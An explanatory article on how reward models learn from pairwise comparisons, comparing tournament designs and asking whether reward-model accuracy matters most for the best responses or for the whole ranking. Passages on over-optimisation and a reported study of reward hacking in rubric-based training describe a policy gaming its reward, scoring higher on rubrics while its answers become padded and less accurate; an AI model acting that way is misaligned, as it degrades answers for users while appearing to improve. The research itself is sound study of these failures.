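# Which Comparisons a Reward Model Needs: Finding the Best Response or Ordering Them All

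## How reward models learn from comparisons and how tournaments rank

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers is better. Developers use these comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns a single number to a prompt and response. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt.

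The judgements are expensive, so it matters which pairs of responses the annotators see. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about half a million dollars. Organisers of chess and sports competitions similarly have time for only so many matches, and the schedule determines how much the results reveal about the entrants. Research on tournament design compares schedules partly on this basis. Devriesere, Csató and Goossens (2024), in *Tournament design*, use *efficacy* to mean a tournament's ability to reveal the true but hidden ranking of its participants.

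### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a policy has produced eight responses to one prompt, say a request to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. Call them A to H, from best to worst, though the developers do not know this order. An annotator sees two of the responses and picks the better one, and the dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Annotators sometimes also mark how much better the chosen response is, but most pipelines keep only which response was chosen.

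Annotators disagree with one another, so the method that turns their choices into scores has to allow for upsets. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams. It gives each item $i$ a score $r_i$ and makes the chance that $i$ beats $j$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

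Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter.

One way to derive this formula is to attribute the randomness to differences between annotators. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that every response has a fixed true value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to it and always picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution gives a slightly different curve, known as the Thurstone model.

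A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The developers adjust its parameters $\theta$ so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising this loss over the dataset $D$ of chosen responses $y_c$ and rejected responses $y_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

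A pair that the model orders correctly by two points adds about 0.13 to the loss, while a pair it orders incorrectly by the same margin adds about 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the model's scores most for pairs it gets wrong, and hardly at all for pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin. The loss doesn't depend on where a pair sits in the ranking, so an annotator's choice between A and B counts the same as a choice between G and H.

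### From scores to a better policy

The simplest use of a trained reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning does change it. In each round the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An optimiser then makes some of the responses more likely and others less so. What decides the direction is the advantage of a response, meaning how far its reward lies above or below the policy's average. The optimiser is solving the following problem:

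$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The divergence is the average, over responses sampled from $\pi$, of the log ratio of each response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) still presents this objective, together with the Bradley-Terry loss, as the standard pipeline.

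The penalty is there because the reward model's score is a proxy reward, an imperfect estimate of the quality developers care about, which is called the true reward. Past a certain point in training, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, a failure called over-optimisation.

If the policy samples all eight responses and the reward model ranks A first, best-of-n returns A regardless of how the other seven are ordered. Reinforcement learning also uses the scores of B to H to update the policy.

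### Eight responses in three formats

We can treat the eight responses as entrants in a tournament, where each match is one annotator's judgement of one pair. For now, we assume that annotators never make mistakes.

In a knockout tournament, the loser of each match is out. Organisers often seed the first round, using a prior estimate of strength to keep the strongest entrants from meeting early. With eight entrants, the standard bracket pairs first with eighth, fourth with fifth, second with seventh and third with sixth. When the entrants are responses, the seeds might come from an older reward model.

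A Swiss-system tournament runs for a fixed number of rounds and eliminates nobody. Each round pairs entrants with similar scores so far, without repeating a pair. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (Csató and Sziklai, 2026) traces the system's first use to a Swiss chess tournament in 1895. Bridge, Go and e-sports tournaments now use it too. In a round-robin, every entrant meets every other.

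With correct seeds, and with the same first round for the Swiss system, the schedules look like this:

| Format | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Comparisons | Pairs left undecided (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | A–H, D–E, B–G, C–F | A–D, B–C | A–B | 7 | 16 |
| Swiss system, three rounds | A–H, D–E, B–G, C–F | A–D, B–C, E–H, F–G | A–B, C–E, D–F, G–H | 12 | 4 |
| Round-robin | all 28 pairs, spread over seven rounds | | | 28 | 0 |

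A pair of responses counts as decided here if the two were compared directly, or if other comparisons imply their order (A beat D and D beat E, so A is better than E).

The knockout proves that A is the best, because a chain of results runs from A down to every other response. For example, A beat B, B beat C and C beat F, so A ranks above F. The knockout proves little else, since 315 orderings of the eight responses fit the same seven results. Even second place is open, because B, D and H all lost only to A. Correct seeding hides this weakness by putting B, the second best, in the final. Without seeds, the draw might be A–B, C–D, E–F and G–H. A still wins, but B loses in the first round and the losing finalist is E, the fifth best.

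A knockout can yield a full ranking if the losers play on for the lower places. In *The efficacy of tournament designs*, Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021) add these matches so they can compare formats on complete rankings. With eight entrants, this brings the knockout to 12 comparisons, as many as three Swiss rounds. But a first-round loser can still finish no higher than fifth, so the extra matches don't correct for a bad draw.

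In the Swiss schedule above, A finishes with three wins and H with none. B, C and D have two wins each, and E, F and G have one. Csató and Sziklai describe this as the general pattern for eight entrants and three rounds when the stronger side always wins, with only first and last place coming out right. Tie-breaks may not fix this. The common Buchholz rule, which ranks tied entrants by the total score of their opponents, wrongly puts D above C and F above E here.

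Some of this loss comes from ranking by number of wins, not from the choice of pairs. The Swiss rules would also have allowed C–D and E–F in the third round. E would then end with two wins and D with one, although D beat E in round one. Yet those twelve comparisons include every pair of neighbours, from A–B down to G–H, so tracing who beat whom would recover the entire order. A reward model is trained on the pairs themselves, not on the points table. For preference data, then, which pairs a format generates is a separate question from how good its official ranking is.

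The round-robin compares every pair, which takes four times as many comparisons as the knockout. If the comparisons contain no errors, its win totals run from seven down to zero whether A is far better than B or only slightly better, so they show the order of the responses but not how far apart they are in quality. OpenAI used something close to this format for InstructGPT, whose methods it reused for ChatGPT. According to Lambert, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the developers trained on every pair that the ranking implied, or 28 pairs for eight responses. They kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch because those pairs share responses, and the reward model overfitted when they were scattered through the data.

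Annotators make mistakes, and the formats differ in how much one mistake affects the result. Suppose A's score is one point above that of every rival it meets. A wins each match with probability 0.73 and three in a row with probability 0.39, so a single-match knockout would usually pick a different winner. In the Swiss system, an early loss takes away one of A's three possible points, but A can still win. In the round-robin, A has six other results to offset the loss.

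### Two standards for a good ranking

Top-end discrimination is the ability to tell the best responses from good ones. A full ordering ranks every response correctly. Sziklai and colleagues measure the two separately. For the top, they add up the true ranks of the entrants that finish in the first k places and divide by the smallest possible total, so a perfect score is 1. For the whole list, they count inversions, which are pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order.

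The list A, B, C, H, G, F, E, D scores a perfect 1 on the top-three measure, and best-of-n with these eight samples would return the best response, A. But the list contains 10 inversions, so a reward model that produced it would score the better response higher in 18 of the 28 pairs, a ranking accuracy of 64%. The list B, A, C, D, E, F, G, H has one inversion and an accuracy of 96%, but best-of-n would return B.

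Neither measure is quite enough alone. The top-three measure gives C, B, A the same perfect score as A, B, C, and a plain count of inversions gives the same penalty for swapping A and B as for swapping G and H. Sziklai and colleagues therefore also use a weighted count with larger penalties for errors near the top. With eight entrants, the penalty for swapping the first two is three times the penalty for swapping the last two.

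### Where the analogy is loose

A tournament ranks a fixed set of entrants, but a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the tournament on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare language models. Its 130 models have more than 1.7 million comparisons between them, or over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses get N/2 comparisons, whereas estimating a separate score for every entrant takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N.

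In the example, collection usually stops after the first round of the knockout. A has beaten H and B has beaten G, but no chain of results connects A with B. The reward model links them by scoring responses on their features. If clear explanations beat muddled ones across thousands of unrelated pairs, the model can rank two clear explanations above a muddled one without any match among the three. This is why a reward model can work on such sparse data. A comparison can therefore be worth collecting for what it teaches the model about other responses, a benefit that tournament organisers don't have to consider.

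The entrants also change during training. The policy may stop producing responses as poor as F, G or H, and its new best response may be better than A. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the responses come from the current policy or a closely related model. For that reason, developers often collect the data in successive batches, as Meta did in 14 stages for its Llama 2 models.

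Knockout and Swiss pairings depend on earlier results, so each round must finish before the next can be set. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) apply Swiss pairing to preference collection. They note that the standard practice of comparing random pairs avoids this wait because developers can prepare all the pairs in advance. They also acknowledge that ranking the annotated items well is only the first part of the job, since the reward model must then supply a signal for text outside that set.

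Tournament results can suggest which comparisons to collect, but settling the matter also requires evidence from training. If annotators can judge only a limited number of pairs, should they judge those that identify the best responses or those that put all the responses in order? One reason to focus on the best is that the policy is supposed to end up producing good responses. One reason to order them all is that reinforcement learning also uses the scores of middling and poor responses. The answer may also depend on the policy, in which case the comparisons worth collecting are those among the responses it currently produces.

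## The view that only the top of the ranking matters

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, so a reward model's mistakes about those responses should do the most damage. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalised this intuition in a theorem and studied it in training experiments. They argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from the reward model's failure to distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. Since every reward model will contain some errors, they think developers should focus on removing errors about the best responses.

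### Why training favours high scores

The argument starts from the training objective, which is the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out step by step which policy maximises it. For a single prompt, dividing the objective by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

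Now multiply each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the new probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In terms of this new distribution, the quantity to minimise is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

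A response's probability therefore grows exponentially with its score. If the starting policy produces the eight responses A to H from the earlier example equally often, and each scores 0.125 lower than the one before, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 produces A 71% of the time, B 20%, and the other six about 8% combined. With β = 1, it produces A 19% of the time and H 8%. At the lower β, if the reward model swapped the scores of A and B, the resulting policy would mostly produce B, while swapping the scores of G and H would change almost nothing.

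Zhang and colleagues extend this reasoning from a handful of responses to a whole distribution. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of the starting policy's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each reward is then a percentile, so a response with a true reward of 0.9 is better than 90% of what the starting policy produces. A trained policy's average true reward is therefore also its win rate against the starting policy. The theorem also assumes that the proxy reward is a function $f$ of the true reward and has the same uniform distribution, so the reward model's errors can change the order of responses but not the overall distribution of scores.

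Under these assumptions, the average true reward of the optimal policy is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)}$$

Here $u$ is a proxy score and $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true reward of the responses that receive it. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives the most weight to responses with high proxy scores. The theorem also shows that the KL divergence depends only on β. So for a given β, two reward models that order the responses differently move the policy equally far from its starting point, but the resulting policies may differ greatly in quality.

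At β = 0.1, the top tenth of responses by proxy score makes up about 63% of the optimal policy's output, and the bottom half makes up about 0.7%. At β = 1, the figures are about 15% and 38%, fairly close to the starting policy's 10% and 50%. The case for concentrating on the top is therefore stronger when the policy is optimised more strongly.

Real reward scores are rarely uniform, but a normal distribution gives similar results. The exponential weighting shifts that distribution upwards without changing its width. In the uniform case, β = 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 1.3. Under the normal distribution, the same divergence corresponds to a shift of 1.6 standard deviations, and the top tenth again makes up 63% of the output. The bottom half makes up 5%, somewhat more than in the uniform case.

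### How much of the top has to be right

Zhang and colleagues used the theorem to calculate win rates for reward models that order some responses correctly and the rest backwards. When the top responses are ordered backwards, the win rate can look acceptable while the policy stays close to its starting point, but it collapses as the policy moves away. When the top 10% are ordered correctly and everything below them is backwards, the win rate quickly approaches the optimum once the KL divergence is moderate. With the top 40% correct, it is already close to optimal. They conclude that a reward model can guide reinforcement learning well if it ranks the high-quality responses accurately.

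The table below, calculated from their formula, shows how much this depends on the strength of the optimisation. In the last two columns, the reward model ranks all the remaining responses in reverse, the worst possible ordering of them.

| β | KL divergence | Output from top tenth | Win rate, all correct | Win rate, top 40% correct | Win rate, top 10% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 15% | 58% | 55% | 47% |
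| 0.1 | 1.30 | 63% | 90% | 89% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 86% | 95% | 95% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

A reward model that gets only the top 10% right comes close to a perfect one at β = 0.02, when almost all of the policy's output comes from that tenth. At β = 0.1 it misses most of the possible gain. At β = 1 it makes the policy slightly worse than before training, because 85% of the output still comes from the part of the ranking that is backwards. Getting the top 40% right is much safer and loses at most three percentage points at any of these settings. But 40% is a broad definition of the top. With eight responses, it means putting A, B and C in order and keeping D to H below them.

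In these two scenarios, the best responses always receive the highest scores, so the reward model never mistakes a poor response for an excellent one. The theorem also makes the proxy reward depend on true reward alone, so equally good responses get the same score, even if one is longer or more flattering. Real reward models do make such mistakes. Because the weight $e^{u/\beta}$ applies to the proxy score, training will treat a poor response that scores 0.95 as one of the best. To be accurate at the top, a reward model must therefore also recognise poor responses as poor, and comparisons among A, B and C don't directly teach it to do so.

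### Best-of-n keeps only the winner

Best-of-n sampling supports this view more directly, because only the winner matters. Suppose a policy produces 16 responses and a perfect scorer picks the best. The probability that all 16 fall outside the policy's top tenth is 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 19%, so the user receives a top-tenth response about 81% of the time. A knockout tournament would be enough to find the best response, without fully ranking the other 15.

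Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, use a similar argument to bound the win rate. Suppose best-of-n gets n responses from the starting policy and its opponent gets one. The best of all n + 1 responses is among best-of-n's with probability n/(n + 1), so best-of-n can win at most that often, or 94% of the time for n = 16.

Best-of-n is also close to the optimal policy from reinforcement learning. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-n's KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$ and that the two methods become equivalent as n grows. For n = 16, this bound is 1.84. In the uniform setting of Zhang and colleagues, an optimal policy with that divergence takes 82% of its output from the top tenth and wins 94% of the time, which is almost exactly the same as best-of-16.

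With more samples, the relevant part of the ranking becomes very narrow. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true reward of the winner as

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average true reward of the responses at percentile $u$ of the proxy scores. With 64 samples, nearly half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. A reward model could be wrong about that 1% of responses and still do well on a test of ranking accuracy, since very few of the test pairs would involve them.

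With few samples, however, ordinary ranking accuracy is what counts. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study tasks where every response is either correct or incorrect. Going from one sample to two helps if a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. As the number of samples grows, the result comes to depend on which group produces the more extreme high scores. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, and the correct responses score higher on average but the incorrect ones vary more. Best-of-n then improves at first and later gets worse. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly $n^{\star}$ samples, given by

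$$\ln n^{\star}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the mean scores of correct and incorrect responses, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ are their standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this happens at about 7 samples. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it takes about 3,000. A developer who never samples more than a few dozen responses would notice the problem in the first case but not in the second.

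Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, bound the harm that a reward model's average errors can do. They measure how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about two random responses from the starting policy. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so it can magnify these disagreements at most N-fold. If the reward model is wrong about 1% of pairs, then with N = 10 the true win rate against the starting policy is at most 10 percentage points below the win rate implied by the reward model's scores. At a 20% error rate, the bound reaches 100 points at N = 5 and guarantees nothing. Good average accuracy therefore provides a useful guarantee only when errors are rare or N is small.

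In practice, reward models that do badly at the top also tend to rank badly overall. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the eighth of responses that the reward model scored highest was worse than the average response. The researchers then tested how well two measures predicted where taking fewer than 32 samples would give better results. Quality at the top scored 0.983 and overall ranking accuracy scored 0.972, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference could be due to chance. These results cover at most 32 samples, so they don't rule out errors that would appear only with hundreds.

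Some simulations by Gui and colleagues also show that errors in scoring poor responses can put one of them at the top of the ranking. When the scoring errors were largest for the worst responses, best-of-n could do worse than picking a response at random, because a few bad responses with very large positive errors outscored all the good ones. In one of the failing cases, the proxy still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

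### Rubrics built from great responses

To test their view in training, Zhang and colleagues needed rewards that were accurate for the best responses, but an untrained policy rarely produces excellent ones. They therefore took examples from stronger models. They worried that a reward model fitted to comparisons of these examples would learn the stronger models' superficial traits, so they used rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

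Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write an initial rubric for each prompt, then revise it to capture what distinguished two responses to that prompt. In one version of the experiment, both responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model they classed as "good". In another, both came from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they classed as "great". They also tried repeating the revision with four great pairs, each time scoring all the candidates with the current rubric and using the two highest-scoring responses as the next pair. A final version drew the candidates from 16 leading models to make them more diverse.

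Comparing two great responses can reveal criteria that a rubric lacks, as with one medical prompt about a girl with pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a blood clot in a vein behind the eyes, called it an emergency and recommended antibiotics. The initial rubric gave each 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response mentioned, and another about other nerves the clot might affect. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

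The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. Zhang and colleagues trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt, here 16, and compares each one's reward with the group's average. GPT-4.1-mini checked responses against the criteria during training. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 compared the trained policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. There were two sets of general prompts, one that the team selected by hand and one from LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena.

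The table gives the policy's win rates in percent. The last two columns show how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better. The high-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the low-reward pairs from the untrained Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Rubric used in training | General, selected | General, LMArena | Health | Finance | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs |
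|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 5.8 | – | – |
| Initial rubric | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

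One great pair produced a better policy than one good pair on every set of prompts, and more great pairs helped further. Replacing the initial rubric with the most diverse one also raised scores on professional benchmarks, from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and from 0.269 to 0.302 on a finance benchmark. The gains over imitating good answers were less consistent. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy directly on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, it won 35.9% of comparisons on the selected general prompts and 25.8% in health, more than with reinforcement learning on the initial rubric in both cases.

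They also ran longer training in health and finance to look for over-optimisation. With the initial rubric or a single pair, the win rate and the benchmark score peaked early and then fell quickly. With the iteratively refined, diverse rubrics, both held up until late in training. This is the pattern one would expect if errors at the top cause over-optimisation.

### Did accuracy at the top cause the gains?

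Refinement improved accuracy most on the high-reward pairs, where it rose from 40.3% to 49.2% with four great pairs. On the low-reward pairs, it rose from 66.2% to 69.8% with the diverse rubrics. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, which lowers the high-reward figures because rubrics often give two strong responses the same score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from breaking ties, as in the medical example, rather than from correcting wrong judgements.

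The best evidence for their explanation is the step from one good pair to one great pair. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on the high-reward pairs and fell by 1.2 on the low-reward pairs, yet the policy improved in every domain. In the step from four great pairs to four diverse ones, accuracy instead fell by 1.3 points on the high-reward pairs and rose by 0.9 on the low-reward pairs, and the policy again improved in every domain. The rubric that produced the policy with the highest win rates had the best accuracy of any rubric on the low-reward pairs, but not on the high-reward pairs. Changes of about one point could easily be chance in a test with 1,000 prompts, so neither drop is strong evidence. The results are consistent with both the idea that accuracy at the top drives the gains and the idea that a better rubric helps throughout the ranking.

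A further problem is that GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the trained policies. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4.1's preferences to stand in for the true reward, so that disagreements between the source of the rewards and the final judge couldn't distort the comparison. This is a reasonable way to test the theory, which concerns how well a proxy matches a given standard, but it provides much less evidence that the responses are better by anyone else's standard. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a related risk, in which a judge inflates the scores of a model trained on data from a model related to the judge.

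Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but its original grader is also GPT-4.1, as *MeditronFO* (2026) points out, so it may not be a fully independent check. A different grader can change the results. With Gemma-4-31B as the grader, one model scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark than OpenAI had reported, and 6.4 points lower on one part of it. Both shifts are larger than the five-point gain from refining the rubrics. A shared grader could still rank the policies correctly if it favoured them all equally, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report results from a second grader.

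Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did use judges from several companies. Three of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical questions and compared it with its untrained version, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The judges found the trained model's answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and very little of it penalised errors or padding.

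This result shows that a policy can reach the top of a rubric's ranking while its answers get worse. Adding criteria that separate two great answers won't necessarily prevent this, because the flaw may be one that neither answer has, such as padding. The result doesn't refute the earlier study, because Mahmoud and colleagues took their rubrics from an existing collection and didn't refine them on great responses, and the GPT-4.1 judge in the earlier study hadn't seen the rubrics.

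Zhang and colleagues ran a small experiment in health to test whether the findings carry over from rubrics to reward models fitted to comparisons. GPT-4.1 chose the better response in each pair. They fitted Bradley-Terry reward models to its choices and used them to train the same policy.

| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the untrained policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
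| Pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both sets | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training on comparisons between great responses gave a worse policy than training on comparisons between the policy's own ordinary ones. Using both sets raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the Gemini pairs taught the reward model superficial features that a language-model judge rates highly. They also note that other teams have used responses from other models successfully, but with far more data (up to 20 million examples, compared with about 5,000 here).

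The Gemini pairs differed from the policy's own pairs in both style and quality, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference caused the harm, or whether comparisons among the policy's own best responses would have worked better. But the experiment does show that making a reward model accurate about the best responses is different from training it on comparisons among them. A developer who accepted the theorem and spent the whole budget comparing excellent responses from a stronger model would, in this case, have done better to compare the policy's own responses.

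## The view that the whole order matters

Developers usually train and test reward models as if every part of the ranking mattered equally, but few researchers have argued that it does. Neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the standard test, ranking accuracy, gives extra weight to pairs near the top. One argument for weighting pairs equally is that some training rules use the rank of every response to update the policy, so an error anywhere in the ranking has some effect on the update. Another is that a reward model may need comparisons across the whole range to learn a consistent scale, even if only the top of that scale matters.

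### All the pairs from one ranking

OpenAI had practical reasons for training InstructGPT's reward model on every pair in its labellers' rankings. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), ranking several responses at once sped up the collection of comparisons. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The loss for each prompt is the average over its pairs. Lambert points out that prompts with more responses would otherwise add more to the total loss because they produce more pairs. OpenAI kept each prompt's pairs together to prevent overfitting. This also saves computation, because the model can score each response once and reuse the score in every pair that includes it.

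The pairs from one ranking are far from independent. If a labeller mistakenly puts F first, all five pairs between F and the better responses A to E are wrong. Such mistakes are probably common, since InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

With eight responses, 21 of the 28 pairs don't include the best one. OpenAI's stated reasons, speed and less overfitting, are unrelated to whether those 21 pairs help the policy. InstructGPT therefore shows that training on the whole order can work, but not that it is necessary.

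Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency, so its scores can be any increasing function of the true reward. They reason that the model is used to identify good responses, and best-of-n returns the same response whichever increasing function the scores follow. A correct full order is therefore sufficient for best-of-n, but not necessary, because only the top-ranked response is returned.

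### Training rules that use every rank

Reinforcement learning normally depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, but some training rules use only the order. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies one such rule to tournament rankings. The rule gives the response in position k of N a reward of 1 − k/(N − 1), with k = 0 for the top response. It then standardises the rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The first row of the table shows the resulting advantages for eight responses.

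| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised ranks | +1.53 | +1.09 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |
| Ranks spaced from +2 to −2 | +2.00 | +1.43 | +0.86 | +0.29 | −0.29 | −0.86 | −1.43 | −2.00 |
| Example scores | 8.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Standardised example scores | +2.63 | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.42 | −0.47 | −0.52 |

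With standardised ranks, swapping two neighbours shifts each one's advantage by 0.44, wherever they are in the list. If the reward model swaps A and B, training still makes both more likely, but swapping D and E reverses the signs of their updates, so training makes D less likely and E more likely.

That matters less than it may seem, because both advantages were already close to zero. Suppose the eight responses are equally likely, their true quality falls in equal steps, and a small update changes each one's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. The gain in average quality is then proportional to Spearman's rank correlation between the reward model's order and the true one, which is 1 when the two orders match. Swapping any two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.976, so swapping D and E loses the same 2.4% of the gain as swapping A and B. Swapping A and H lowers it to −0.17,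 and the update makes the policy worse even though the other six responses are in the right places.

This calculation covers one small step. The exponential weighting that favours top-ranked responses builds up over many such steps, so an update that uses every rank evenly can still lead to a final policy that mostly produces the best responses.

The order of the middle responses matters less when training uses the scores themselves. GRPO normally standardises the raw scores, as in the last row of the table. Because A's example score is so far above the rest, A is the only response with a positive advantage, and swapping two neighbours among the other seven shifts their advantages by only 0.05. When a reward model confuses two responses, it often gives them similar scores, so GRPO gives them similar advantages. A rank rule would still put their advantages a full step apart.

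Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *GRRM* that under GRPO "any ranking inversion" misleads the policy. They built a reward model for translation that reads all the candidate translations together, compares them in writing, then ranks and scores them. They trained it to maximise the share of pairs it ordered correctly. Its ranking accuracy averaged 64.4% across six outside tests, compared with 48.6% for a similar model that judged each translation separately and 62.1% for a Bradley-Terry reward model.

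Yang and colleagues' model owed its lead over the Bradley-Terry model entirely to one test, a set of difficult passages with idioms and slang, on which it scored 73.9% against 58.8%. On the other five tests, the Bradley-Terry model was slightly ahead on average. In the difficult test, the models had to prefer an expert's translation to the best of four machine translations. So although Yang and colleagues trained their model to learn the whole order, its clearest improvement over the usual method was in telling the best translations apart.

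*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for using ranks. A reward model learns from comparisons, so they expect it to be more reliable about which response is better than about how much better it is. Their rule ranks the responses and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 to −2. They trained models of three sizes with eight responses per prompt and had GPT-5 compare the results with GRPO's after the same number of steps. For the largest model, the rank-trained policy won between 52% and 61% of the comparisons on summaries and between 46% and 59% on chat, depending on the checkpoint and sampling temperature. It typically reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. *G3PO* (2026) restates the *GOPO* rule in work on combining preference-based rewards with automatically checkable ones.

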